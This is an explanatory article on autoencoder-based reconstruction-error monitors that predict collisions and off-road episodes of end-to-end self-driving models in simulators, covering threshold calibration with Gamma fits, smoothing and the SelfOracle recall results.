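# Autoencoder reconstruction loss as a predictor of self-driving misbehaviour in simulation

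## What is a reconstruction-error monitor, and what is it meant to foresee?

A reconstruction-error monitor is a program that runs alongside a self-driving model and raises an alarm when the camera images stop resembling ordinary driving. It compresses each image, rebuilds it from the compressed version and measures how much the copy differs from the original. This difference, the reconstruction error, is larger for unfamiliar scenes than for familiar ones. Researchers have tested such monitors mostly in driving simulators, where a car can crash repeatedly without hurting anyone, to find out whether a rising error predicts a collision or a departure from the road.

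*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) illustrates the idea with four laps of a simulated track, driven by a model that learned to steer in sunshine. The first lap is sunny, and the reconstruction error stays low. Light rain on the second lap raises the error moderately, and the car stops following the centre of the road. The sun returns for the third lap. The fourth lap takes place at night in heavy rain, and the error rises past the alarm threshold and the car drives off the road. A single run chosen as an illustration proves little, but the rest of the research is essentially about how often this pattern holds.

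### Learning to steer from a human driver

The car in that example runs on an end-to-end driving model, a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering or other control commands. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at NVIDIA described the best-known example, DAVE-2, in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They recorded about 72 hours of people driving and kept only the frames in which the driver was holding a lane. They then trained a nine-layer network to steer from a single front-camera image, minimising the mean squared difference between its command and the driver's. A network trained only on good driving slowly drifts off the road because it has no examples of recovery. The team therefore added images shifted and rotated away from the lane centre, each paired with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

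The network was never told what a lane marking is, which makes the method attractive but also makes an outside monitor look useful. Bojarski and colleagues note that the part of the network that finds the road can't be clearly separated from the part that steers, so engineers have no internal lane detector to monitor for failures.

The simulator studies use NVIDIA's DAVE-2 design but train it on their own data, which makes the driving model more fragile than NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's training drives included rain, snow, fog and night. Stocco and Calzana trained their version on 41,546 images from laps of the simulator's tracks, driven in its default fair weather at no more than 30 mph. *Predicting Safety-Critical Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Autoencoders*, a 2020 summary of the same project by Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, equates nominal conditions with sunny weather, in which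 they trained the models to drive without any misbehaviour. More generally, nominal conditions are those on which both the driving model and the monitor were trained, and anything unlike the training data is out-of-distribution.

Stocco and Calzana explain why failure can't be defined frame by frame, for example by calling the model wrong when it steered five degrees and the right answer was eight. Nobody knows the best steering angle on a new stretch of road, and even if somebody did, there is no obvious size at which a deviation becomes an error. Speed also matters. In their example, a model might take a 90-degree bend at one steering angle when driving at 60 mph and at half that angle when driving at 30.

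Small errors can also cancel out. In a closed loop, where each command moves the car and so changes the next image, the next command can correct a slightly late turn, or the error can grow. Stocco and Tonella point out in *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* that a series of small errors may end in a crash that nobody can trace to any single error.

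In Stocco and Calzana's definition, a driving model misbehaves when its outputs cause the whole system that contains it to break a requirement, so misbehaviour is judged by what the car does rather than by individual commands. A jerky ride would count if comfort were a requirement. The four researchers behind the paper consider only safety failures, namely collisions and out-of-bound episodes, in which the car leaves the drivable road. Misbehaviour and failure mean the same thing here, and in studies with marked lanes they also cover leaving the lane. NVIDIA's engineers had already taken a similar approach with DAVE-2. They trained it on steering error, but in simulation they scored it by how often the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, and counted each occurrence as a human takeover.

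### The autoencoder and its variational cousin

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress an input and rebuild it from the compressed code. Its encoder *f* turns an image *x*, made of *D* pixel values, into a code *z* = *f*(*x*) of *Z* numbers, where *Z* is far smaller than *D*. Its decoder *g* turns the code back into an image *x′* = *g*(*z*). Training adjusts both halves to reduce the reconstruction error, or reconstruction loss, which is usually the mean squared difference between *x* and *x′* over all pixels.

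The autoencoder's code must be smaller than the image, because otherwise the network could simply copy its input. With a small code, the network has to use its limited capacity for features that recur in the training images, such as the shape of the road and the colour of the verge in sunlight. The code does not capture streaks of rain across a dark road, so the rebuilt image loses or distorts them. Stocco and Tonella warn that a code that is too large may rebuild strange images well too, causing the monitor to miss them, while one that is too small spoils ordinary images and causes false alarms.

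Many of the monitors use a variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). Here the encoder's output for an image is a small cloud of possible codes: a Gaussian distribution *q*(*z*|*x*), with a mean *μ* and a spread *σ* for each dimension of the code. The decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn out of that cloud. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

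$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\left[\log p(x|z)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The expectation is the reconstruction term. It is small when the decoder, given a code from the cloud, assigns high probability to the original image, and under the common assumption of Gaussian pixel noise of fixed size it reduces to squared error plus a constant. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) compares the cloud with a fixed prior *p*(*z*), normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and spread 1 in every dimension. For Gaussians it has an exact form:

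$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

The KL term is zero for a dimension with *μ* = 0 and *σ* = 1, and about 6.3 (our arithmetic) for one with *μ* = 3 and *σ* = 0.1, a tight cloud far from the centre. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a network trained without this penalty can give each training image its own distant, narrow cloud, which helps reconstruction but leaves the space of codes fractured. The KL term makes the clouds overlap near the centre, so that neighbouring codes decode to similar-looking images. Whether this helps a monitor has to be tested, and in Stocco and Calzana's tests a plain autoencoder with a single hidden layer did about as well as the VAE.

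Neither kind needs examples of crashes for training. The input image is also the target, so the images need no labels, and the training set consists of ordinary driving. This suits the problem because dangerous conditions are too rare and varied for anyone to collect a representative set in advance. Stocco and Calzana observe that engineers who did have such images would use them to train a better driving model.

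The drawback is that the autoencoder learns which images are familiar, not which are dangerous. Using it to predict a crash assumes that a scene new to the monitor is also new to the driving model, and that the driving model copes badly with it. Stocco and Tonella advise training both on the same images, which makes the first half of the assumption plausible. They also concede that the second half can fail. A driving model may generalise better than its monitor, which leads to false alarms, and a monitor that generalises too well will give no warning before the car leaves the road.

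### Two simulators and the failures they can show

Most of the early evidence comes from a simulator that Udacity, an online education company, built so that students could practise cloning a driver's behaviour from images and steering angles. Campus Technology's *Udacity Releases Self-Driving Car Simulator Source Code* (2017) reported that the company released the source code in February 2017. In the simulator, a single car drives alone round a closed circuit and only has to stay on the road. The software came with two tracks, and Stocco and Calzana added a third. The three tracks, Lake, Jungle and Mountain, recur in later work.

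The researchers also had to add bad weather and a crash detector to the Udacity simulator. Rain ranges from 100 to 10,000 particles a second. Snow, fog and a day–night cycle work in a similar way, each intensifying and fading over 60 seconds. The crash detector is a mesh around the car that registers every contact. Contact with anything but the road counts as a crash or an out-of-bound episode, after which the software puts the car back in a safe position and the run continues. The simulator can therefore show a car hitting a roadside object or running off the track, but it has no other vehicles or pedestrians, so it can't show rear-end collisions or someone stepping off a kerb.

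Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) presented *CARLA*, an open-source simulator of urban driving with two towns, moving cars, pedestrians who may cross anywhere, and 18 combinations of weather and light. Users choose the number and position of the cameras, and can add exact depth readings and labels for what each pixel shows. The software logs driving in the opposite lane, driving on the sidewalk, and collisions with cars, pedestrians or fixed objects. CARLA has since grown. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses six of its town maps, and *CARJAN* (2025) lists simulated lidar (laser ranging) among its sensors. Two experiments in CARLA may therefore differ considerably in their towns, driving conditions and sensors.

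The 2017 paper also suggests that some kinds of novelty impair a driving model more than others. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained an end-to-end model on human driving in one town, in four kinds of weather, and then tested whether it could drive through traffic to a destination. It arrived in 83% of trials under training conditions, 82% in new weather and 38% in a new town. In new weather, however, the average distance between collisions with other cars fell from 3.26 km to 1.86 km. Still, a model trained in varied weather can cope with a good deal of unfamiliar weather, and an alarm that treats all novelty alike can't distinguish those conditions from ones that make the model fail.

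### From novelty to crashes

The idea predates both simulators and began on a real vehicle. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained small networks to steer the Navlab test vehicle, and in 1992 he had them also rebuild the input image from the internal code that produced the steering. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* reports a correlation of 0.92 between the reconstruction error and the gap between the network's steering and a person's, measured on a quarter-mile stretch where a single-lane path became a two-lane street. The correlation is high, but it comes from one short stretch. Pomerleau used the error to set the vehicle's speed and to choose between networks trained for different roads. His network's shared code also tied reconstruction to steering more closely than a separate autoencoder is tied to the driving model it monitors.

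Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, put a separate autoencoder on a camera-guided robot. In familiar kinds of surroundings, the robot relied on its learned network and moved 50% faster than a cautious baseline. When the autoencoder marked an image as novel, the robot switched to the cautious behaviour. The robot used novelty to choose a controller, not to predict a particular collision.

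Software testers instead approached the problem by analogy with programs that reject malformed input. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared incoming road images with training images, using features from a network pretrained for image recognition rather than an autoencoder. At one threshold, the check rejected all of the rainy images and 85% of the snowy ones, but also 21% of the sunny ones. Because the images were recorded, no car could crash, and the experiment could not show whether the rejected images were dangerous.

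Stocco and Calzana, working with Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella in Lugano, Switzerland, closed that gap in 2019 and 2020 with a tool called SelfOracle. They ran three driving models on the Udacity tracks in good and bad weather and recorded 765 collisions and out-of-bound episodes. They reported that the reconstruction error had crossed its threshold before 77% of these failures. Other groups could then test the claim that reconstruction error predicts crashes.

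Anyone deciding whether to put such a monitor in a car needs to know more than its detection rate. The lead time, the interval between alarm and failure, has to be long enough for a driver or a backup system to take over and brake or steer clear. At 30 mph, the maximum speed in the Udacity experiments, a car covers about 13 metres every second (our arithmetic). The alarm also has to be right often enough that people keep heeding it, which is hard because nearly all driving is uneventful, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. The monitor also has to work outside a simulator. Sunny laps of the same simulated track look much alike, so a modest change stands out. On a real road, the light, traffic and scenery change from one hour to the next, mostly without putting anyone in danger.

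## How does the error on a camera frame become an alarm?

To build SelfOracle, Stocco, Calzana, Weiss and Tonella trained an autoencoder on images of ordinary driving, measured its reconstruction error on those images, and set a threshold that only a small, chosen share of those errors should exceed. During a drive, SelfOracle computes the error on each new frame, averages it with the errors on the frames just before it, and raises an alarm if the average reaches the threshold.

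### One number for each frame

The training images came from ten laps of each track, driven in both directions. Three cameras recorded each moment, giving 124,638 images, of which 41,546 were central views. The team trained the autoencoders on the side views too, and flipped, shifted, shaded or brightened 60% of the inputs to help the networks generalise. Stocco and Tonella later dropped both the side views and these alterations. An autoencoder trained on shaded images may learn to reconstruct the disturbances it should fail on. They also found that one lap per track was enough, since reconstructing an image is much easier than predicting a steering angle from it.

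Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) point out in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* that the only connection between the autoencoder and the driving model is their shared training set. The autoencoder doesn't receive the steering command, so it can't detect when the driving model steers badly in familiar surroundings.

For an image *x* and its rebuilt version *x′*, each *W* pixels wide and *H* high with *C* colour channels (usually three), the reconstruction error is

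$$e = d(x,x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i=1}^{W}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(x_{c,i,j}-x'_{c,i,j}\right)^2$$

Squaring makes one large discrepancy count more than several small ones. Dividing by *WHC* averages the squared errors over all pixel values, so every part of the image has equal weight, whether it shows road or sky.

### Why fit a curve?

Stocco and Tonella mention two classical ways to set a threshold: take the largest error in a set of nominal images, or take a high percentile such as the 95th. The first makes the threshold depend on a single frame, which may be an outlier. It also implies a false alarm rate of zero, although a longer drive would eventually produce a larger error.

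A percentile is safer, but it needs plenty of data beyond the threshold. At a tolerated false alarm rate of one in 10,000, only about four of 41,546 frames lie beyond it (our arithmetic). *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of failure monitors for robots, reports no false alarm rate for its real-world runs because five calibration runs are too few to set a 10% threshold.

Stocco and Calzana instead fitted a smooth curve to the nominal errors and read the threshold off the curve. They chose the Gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers and has a longer tail on the right than on the left. Its density is

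$$f(e)=\frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\,e^{\alpha-1}\exp(-\beta e), \qquad e>0$$

Here *α* is the shape, which controls how lopsided the curve is, *β* is the rate, which squeezes or stretches it, and Γ(*α*) is a constant that makes the total probability one. Stocco and colleagues note in their summary that the tail of this curve approaches zero but never reaches it, so even an error larger than any in the training data gets a small positive probability.

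The fit uses maximum likelihood, meaning that it picks the *α* and *β* under which the recorded errors would have been most probable. With *β* as a rate, the best value is *β* = *α*/*ē*, where *ē* is the mean error. Substituting that leaves one equation for the shape:

$$\log\alpha-\psi(\alpha)=\log\bar e-\overline{\log e}$$

The function *ψ* is the derivative of log Γ. The right-hand side is the logarithm of the mean error minus the mean of the logarithms of the errors, and it grows as the errors become more unequal. No formula gives *α* directly, but Newton's method finds it quickly by improving a guess step by step.

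The engineer then chooses a tolerated false alarm rate *ε* for nominal driving. If *F*(*e*) is the fitted probability of an error no larger than *e*, the threshold is

$$\theta=F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

so that a share *ε* of the curve lies above it. Like the training, this step uses no images of crashes or bad weather. The threshold therefore comes entirely from how variable ordinary driving looks, and nothing in the calculation refers to the error at which a car begins to fail.

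### The worked example

For a variational autoencoder on the DAVE-2 data, Stocco and Calzana obtained *α* = 15 and *β* = 392, which give a mean error of 15/392, or about 0.038, and a standard deviation of about 0.010. We calculated the thresholds below from those two parameters. The last column assumes no smoothing and ten frames a second, the lower end of the simulator's frame rate.

| Tolerated rate *ε* | Threshold *θ* | Average interval between nominal frames over the threshold |
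|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 | 2 seconds |
| 1% | 0.065 | 10 seconds |
| 0.1% | 0.076 | 100 seconds |
| 0.01% | 0.086 | 17 minutes |

A false-alarm rate that is low per frame can still produce many false alarms per hour of driving. Stocco and Calzana gave 0.1% and 0.01% as examples of acceptable rates when they described the method, but they used 5% and 1% in their experiments because the monitor raised hardly any alarms, true or false, at lower rates. *EvoEye* (2026), which presents a driving monitor that keeps improving itself, still uses both rates from those experiments. At unprotected intersections, its initial monitor had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 67.8% at a 5% target and 39.0% at 1%.

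The original paper uses *β* inconsistently in its Gamma calculation. The density formula uses it as a rate, but the likelihood formula and its solution, *β* = *ē*/*α*, use it as a scale, the reciprocal of a rate. The value 392 must be a rate, because as a scale it would make the mean error 15 × 392 = 5,880, whereas the histogram in Stocco and Calzana's 2019 technical report covers errors from about 0.02 to 0.12. A rate of 392 also gives a curve that peaks at a density of about 41 (our arithmetic), which is consistent with the histogram's vertical axis running to 50.

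The errors in this example suggest that pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. If so, the mean squared error of 0.038 on a sunny lap corresponds to a typical discrepancy of about 0.2 per pixel, a fifth of the brightness range. Suppose a strange object covers 1% of the image and the autoencoder gets every one of its pixels wrong by half the range. The object adds 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025 to the error, a quarter of the ordinary variation between frames (our arithmetic), so the monitor would almost certainly miss it. Rain or darkness changes the whole image, so a monitor built on the mean pixel error is much better suited to detecting the weather that Stocco and Calzana tested than a small obstacle on the road.

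### What the fit assumes

Stocco and Calzana justify the Gamma curve by assuming that each pixel's error follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with its own variance. The sum of the squares of these errors follows a Gamma distribution exactly if the errors are independent and have equal variances, but only approximately if the variances differ. In their preprint, they called the normal assumption a reasonable approximation.

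The assumption that pixel errors are independent is much harder to defend. The fitted curve has a standard deviation of 26% of its mean, which is what only thirty independent pixel errors of equal variance would produce (a shape of 15). The driving models received images of 66 × 200 pixels in three channels, or 39,600 values. That many independent errors would produce a shape of 19,800, and their average would hardly vary from frame to frame (our arithmetic). The errors of neighbouring pixels are evidently correlated, as one would expect when an autoencoder blurs a whole tree or misplaces the edge of the road. The Gamma distribution is better understood as a flexible curve that fits the data than as a consequence of how pixel errors arise.

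Stocco and Calzana report that the fitted curve agrees well with the histogram, and this is visible for most of the errors. The fit looks worse in the far tail. In the technical report's plot of observed against fitted quantiles, the observed errors reach about 0.12, but under the fitted curve fewer than one frame in ten million would exceed 0.115 (our arithmetic). This matters little at the 1% threshold, which has hundreds of nominal frames beyond it, but with that many frames an ordinary percentile would have worked almost as well as a curve. Fitting a curve is most useful for very low false alarm rates, and those depend on the far tail, where the fit is worst.

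The likelihood calculation also treats the frames as independent, even though consecutive frames show nearly the same scene at 10 to 13 images a second. The fitted curve can still be about right, but it is based on much less information than the same number of independent frames would provide. Unusual frames also come in runs, for instance all the way round an awkward bend, rather than singly at the intervals in the table.

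SelfOracle also took its nominal errors from the autoencoder's own training images. Networks usually rebuild these slightly better than new images, which would make the threshold too low. Stocco and Tonella describe a more cautious method that uses a separate validation set. Researchers working in CARLA have since tried other scores and thresholds, including distances within the compressed code and conformal prediction, which ranks a new score against a stored set of nominal ones.

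### Averaging out single frames

One badly rebuilt frame seldom affects where the car goes, because the next steering command follows within a tenth of a second. SelfOracle therefore compares the threshold with a moving average of the last *k* errors:

$$y_t=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}e_{t-i}$$

If *k* is 10 and the 1% threshold of 0.065 applies, one frame among nine with the mean nominal error would need an error of about 0.30, eight times the mean, to set off the alarm alone. Averaging also delays the alarm. If the error jumps from 0.038 to 0.08 and stays there, the average crosses the threshold on the seventh frame, a little over half a second later (our arithmetic).

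Stocco and Calzana found that the results hardly changed for values of *k* from 4 to 15. They advise caution about this because the rain, snow, fog and darkness in their tests built up gradually, and a half-second delay matters little when conditions take many seconds to change. A hazard that appears suddenly would be a harder test of the same filter. Stocco and Tonella chose one second of driving, about 13 frames.

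Smoothing also means that the threshold may not produce the false-alarm rate the engineer chose, because the Gamma curve describes the errors on single frames and the alarm depends on averages. If successive errors were independent, averaging 13 of them would shrink their spread by a factor of 3.6, and nominal driving would almost never trigger an alarm. If the errors were identical, averaging would change nothing. Real driving lies between these cases, so only a test drive can show how close the actual rate is to the chosen *ε*.

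### Five ways to rebuild the image

Stocco and Calzana ran this procedure with five networks. Four rebuild the current frame: a simple autoencoder with one hidden layer, a deep one with five fully connected layers, a convolutional one that processes the image in small overlapping patches, and a variational autoencoder. The fifth, an LSTM (long short-term memory network), carries information forward from one input to the next. It predicts the current frame from earlier frames, and its error is the difference between the predicted frame and the recorded one.

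The table gives their results for all three driving models together, in abnormal conditions. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of about three seconds and checked whether each network raised an alarm in the windows that led up to a failure. AUC-ROC is the probability that a random window leading up to a failure scores higher than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC-PRC is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Guessing would give about 0.03, since only about 3% of the windows led up to a failure (our arithmetic).

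| Network | AUC-ROC | AUC-PRC | Recall at *ε* = 5% | Recall at *ε* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | 0.924 | 0.320 | 77% | 56% |
| Simple | 0.907 | 0.312 | 72% | 60% |
| Deep | 0.911 | 0.301 | 56% | 11% |
| Convolutional | 0.864 | 0.255 | 4% | 0% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 0.329 | 10% | 4% |

The LSTM has the highest AUC-PRC but misses nine failures in ten. Both area measures ignore the threshold and measure only whether dangerous windows rank above safe ones. The LSTM ranks them well, but its threshold was too high. At the 5% setting, it should have raised an alarm in about one in twenty windows of nominal driving, but it raised none. A lower threshold would have caught more failures, so the low recall is due more to the calibration than to the network.

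The deep autoencoder's recall falls from 56% to 11% between the two thresholds, so most of the failures it caught had errors only slightly above the nominal range. The simple and variational autoencoders had a wider gap between the nominal range and their errors on failures, and their recall fell far less. The convolutional autoencoder did worst on every measure. Stocco and Calzana don't explain why, but a network that learns small patches of edge and texture may find many of the same patches in a rainy image and reconstruct it too accurately.

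The researchers took the four autoencoders from a tutorial for Keras, a neural-network library. A better-tuned convolutional network might do much better, so these rankings don't settle which design is best. The comparison does show that a very plain network can be enough. Speed was no reason to prefer one autoencoder to another, since each needed about 3 milliseconds per prediction and a new frame arrived only every 77 to 100 milliseconds.

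### How small should the code be?

SelfOracle's variational autoencoder compressed each image into two numbers. Two numbers can record little more than the car's rough position on the track, which helps to explain the typical discrepancy of a fifth of the brightness range. Stocco and Tonella later concluded that two were too few to hold the meaningful differences between training images. They compared codes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 numbers in simulated rain, counting a failure as predicted if the alarm came in the three seconds before it.

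Autoencoders trained on mean squared error caught more failures when they compressed each frame to more numbers. Average recall over the three tracks rose from 66% with two numbers to 81% with four, 83% with eight and 88% with sixteen, and precision rose from 60% to 70%. The gain came from the harder tracks, such as Jungle, where recall rose from 36% to 77%. On Lake, every size caught every failure.

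The number of nominal frames that apparently raised false alarms stayed between about 150 and 160 per track at every code size, because Stocco and Tonella set each threshold at the 95th percentile of that autoencoder's own nominal errors. An autoencoder that reconstructs sunny images badly therefore gets a higher threshold. Small codes lead to missed failures instead, because rain has to raise the error further to trigger an alarm.

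A threshold works only with the autoencoder that produced it. In the four-lap example from the 2019 technical report, the alarm threshold is 0.025, less than half the 5% threshold in the worked example. Stocco and Tonella's thresholds for one of their configurations are 318 on Lake, 326 on Jungle and 253 on Mountain, but their error is scaled differently. Any change to the network, the track or the image format requires fitting the threshold again.

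The code could instead be too large, letting the autoencoder rebuild rainy frames as accurately as sunny ones, but there is little evidence on this. Stocco and Tonella also trained autoencoders with the two-part variational loss, which produced blurrier copies. With that loss, recall peaked at 78% with a code of eight numbers and fell to 73% with sixteen, the largest size they tried. The drop may be the first sign that the code was too large, or it may be chance.

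## What share of failures did the first Udacity experiment predict?

SelfOracle's variational autoencoder raised a timely alarm before 405 of 526 failures (77%) when Stocco, Calzana and colleagues set its threshold for a 5% false alarm rate in sunshine. With the threshold set for a 1% rate, it predicted 294 failures (56%). Both figures depend on what made the simulated cars fail and which alarms the researchers counted as predictions.

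### Seventy-two drives

The team needed recordings of crashes, but the public driving datasets, including Udacity's, had none. The researchers made their own by running trained driving models in weather that was absent from the models' training data.

The researchers used three end-to-end driving models: DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur. The last two came from Udacity's public self-driving challenge. Epoch is a simple network with three convolutional layers. Chauffeur extracts features from each image and chooses a steering angle using the features of the previous 100 images, which we calculate cover eight to ten seconds. The researchers only accepted models that could drive several laps of every track in sunshine without crashing, so poor driving in normal conditions is unlikely to explain the later failures.

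Each model drove each of the three tracks in eight conditions: the default sunshine, a day–night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day–night cycle combined with each of rain, snow and fog. Each of the 72 simulations lasted two laps, at no more than 30 mph. The nine sunny simulations were used to measure false alarms, and the failures came from the other 63.

The light level and the intensity of the weather rose and fell over 60 seconds, so a car might cross the bridge on the Lake track in drizzle on one lap and in a downpour on the next. Each bad-weather recording therefore contains periods the car could handle and periods it couldn't, and a monitor has to distinguish them. The researchers contrast this with a test by Henriksson and colleagues, who trained a variational autoencoder on highway scenes and tried it on city streets, which almost any measure of novelty should distinguish from highways.

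The cars crashed or left the road 765 times, or about six times per lap in the bad-weather runs (our arithmetic). After each failure, the software moved the car to the next marker along the track, so the same bend could cause only one failure per lap.

### Which alarms count as predictions?

The researchers recorded the drives first, then ran the monitors offline over the saved images and checked where the alarms fell. According to the 2019 preprint by Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, they did this to allow a fair comparison with DeepRoad, the input check by Zhang and colleagues, which is much slower. The failures were closed-loop, meaning that the driving model's own commands took the car off the road, but no alarm ever slowed a car or handed over control.

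To score the alarms, the team cut each recording into labelled stretches, working backwards from each failure. The table shows the labels for a failure at frame 1,000, with times that assume ten frames a second.

| Frames | Time relative to the failure | Label | Effect of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 890–919, and earlier blocks of 30 | More than 8 seconds before | Normal windows | Counts as false |
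| 920–949 | 8 to 5 seconds before | Anomalous window | Counts as a correct prediction |
| 950–999 | The last 5 seconds | Reaction period | Too late to count |
| 1,000 | 0 | Failure | – |
| 1,001–1,060 | Up to 6 seconds after | Recovery period | Ignored |

The 50-frame reaction period represents the time a driver or backup system would need to respond. It makes the test demanding, because a monitor that first reacts at frame 960 is scored as having missed the failure. The 60-frame recovery period prevents frames just after one crash from being counted as the lead-up to another.

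The scoring is generous in another respect. An alarm counts as a correct prediction if it is on during the anomalous window, whether it came on at frame 925 or had been on for the past half-minute of rain. A correct prediction therefore doesn't mean that the error rose because a failure was near.

The labelling is also why only 526 of the 765 failures appear in the results. A failure can be scored only if at least 140 clear frames separate it from the previous one: 60 for recovery, 30 for the anomalous window and 50 for the reaction period. The other 239 failures presumably followed an earlier crash too closely. They probably happened in the worst weather, where an alarm was likely to be on already, so excluding them did not necessarily raise the monitor's score. The 77% figure is based on about two-thirds of the failures that occurred.

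The durations in seconds are less certain than the frame numbers. The researchers give a rate of 10 to 13 frames a second, but their sunny test drives average about 6,800 frames a lap and their training drives only about 1,400 (our arithmetic). The durations hold if the cars drove more slowly in the tests, but if the simulator saved images faster, every window was shorter than it appears. Grewal and colleagues later reused some of these recordings alongside newer ones. They found that different machines had recorded at different frame rates, and worked out each simulation's rate separately.

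### Recall for each driving model

This table gives the share of scored failures that each monitor predicted at the two threshold settings. "Simple" is the autoencoder with a single hidden layer.

| Driving model | Scored failures | Variational, 5% / 1% | Simple, 5% / 1% | DeepRoad, 5% / 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 196 | 76% / 55% | 70% / 55% | 33% / 22% |
| Epoch | 209 | 76% / 51% | 70% / 57% | 33% / 21% |
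| Chauffeur | 121 | 81% / 67% | 79% / 71% | 31% / 19% |
| All three | 526 | 77% / 56% | 72% / 60% | 33% / 21% |

The variational autoencoder caught 24 more failures than the simple one at the 5% setting and 20 fewer at the 1% setting. If all 526 failures were independent, the variational autoencoder's 77% detection rate would have a sampling error of about four percentage points either way (our arithmetic). The real uncertainty is larger because the failures are not independent: they come from 63 drives on three tracks, and many happened during the same spell of weather.

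Lowering the threshold from the 1% setting to the 5% setting let the variational autoencoder predict another 111 failures, about a fifth of the total. Before those failures, the reconstruction error peaked between the two thresholds, a range it also reached in some sunny windows. Only 28% of the alarms at the 5% setting came before a failure.

Both autoencoders did best on Chauffeur, which also failed least often. It had one scored failure for every 68 safe windows, compared with one for every 22 for DAVE-2 and one for every 18 for Epoch (our arithmetic). The monitor receives only the images, with no information about which model is steering. The most likely explanation is that Chauffeur coped with moderate weather and failed mainly in severe weather, where reconstruction error is high and easily triggers an alarm. If so, a monitor's recall partly depends on how fragile the driving model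 is. A model that fails in light drizzle will produce failures that the same monitor misses.

The 2019 preprint reports the 77% alongside a false alarm rate of 1% in nominal driving, but its results give 4.6% for that setting. The version published in 2020 omits the claim.

### Good rankings, badly placed thresholds

The LSTM caught only 50 of its 513 scored failures, although it ranked dangerous windows above safe ones about as well as the variational autoencoder did. A monitor can rank windows well and still miss failures if its threshold is too high. For example, if every safe window scored 1, every dangerous window scored 2, and the threshold were 3, the ranking would be perfect but the monitor would never raise an alarm.

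The nine sunny drives were enough to show that the LSTM's threshold was also too high. Lowering it until 5% of the sunny windows set off an alarm would have required no crash data and would probably have brought the LSTM's recall close to 77% too.

The convolutional autoencoder caught 19 failures at the 5% setting and none at the 1% setting. Its threshold at the 5% setting was also somewhat high, raising alarms in only 2.2% of sunny windows. But it was the worst of the five networks at ranking the windows, so a better threshold would have helped it less.

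### The comparison with DeepRoad

The researchers compared SelfOracle with an existing method, DeepRoad's input check. Its code was not available, so they wrote their own version from the published description. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs turns each driving image into a long list of features describing its content and texture. Principal component analysis then reduces the list to three numbers. The novelty score of a new image is its average distance to the 500 nearest images in a sample of 3,000 training images. The researchers replaced SelfOracle's reconstruction error with this score and kept the rest of the system unchanged, including the Gamma curve and the windows.

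DeepRoad predicted 172 of the 526 failures (33%) at the 5% setting and 110 (21%) at the 1% setting, so the variational autoencoder predicted more than twice as many at each setting. DeepRoad was worse at ranking dangerous windows above safe ones, with an AUC-ROC of 0.80. A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap. At the 5% setting, DeepRoad raised alarms in 5.4% of sunny windows, close to the intended 5%. At the 1% setting, it raised alarms in 4% of them, which should have inflated its recall.

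The DeepRoad check took about 45 milliseconds per prediction, roughly fifteen times as long as an autoencoder. Grewal and colleagues later measured 12.8 milliseconds for SelfOracle using only a CPU.

There are two reasons not to read much into SelfOracle's win. Zhang and colleagues designed their check to reject images unlike the training set, and never proposed it for predicting crashes several seconds ahead. They also tested it on rainy and snowy images from videos of hard rain and heavy snow, whereas the Udacity recordings contain a lot of intermediate weather, and the monitor has to measure how severe it is.

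Reducing each image to three numbers may also have weakened DeepRoad's results considerably. Zhang and colleagues chose three dimensions so that they could plot their results, and the reimplementation also used three. Three numbers may be enough to distinguish a blizzard from a sunny day but not to detect fog that thickens gradually. The SelfOracle researchers improved on the original in other ways, using five times as many reference images and a higher resolution. But they were tuning a competitor to their own method, and nobody from the DeepRoad team took part.

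Comparing the autoencoder with a much simpler monitor would have been more informative. Every abnormal condition in the experiment changed the light, the weather or both, so a monitor that tracked only the image's average brightness and contrast, or even a rain sensor and a clock, might have detected many of the same changes. The experiment included no such baseline, so it shows that an autoencoder outperforms a single, more elaborate measure of novelty, but not that predicting these failures requires an autoencoder.

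### Familiar roads in chosen weather

The same four researchers made the weather effects, trained the driving models, built both monitors and scored the results. They made the weather effects themselves because they knew of no open-source simulator that could introduce unexpected conditions in a controlled way. They also published their code, simulator and recordings, which makes the work unusually easy to check. But the 77% recall still depends on their choices. If they had capped the rain at a lower intensity, the remaining failures would have happened in milder weather, and the monitor would probably have missed more of them. More night driving might have raised the recall. Their table reports results separately for each driving model but not for each track or type of weather, so readers can't work out the recall for a different mix.

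Each car drove on the same three tracks that it and the autoencoder had been trained on, and the autoencoder had already seen all the scenery in sunshine. Any rise in the error therefore came from the weather, the light or an unusual position on the road. On an unfamiliar road, the scenery itself would also raise the error. The cars drove without misbehaviour in sunshine, so the recall figures don't cover failures in ordinary weather, such as those of a badly trained model. The researchers found that predictions made about six seconds ahead were nearly as good as later ones, but warned that this might be partly because the weather changed gradually.

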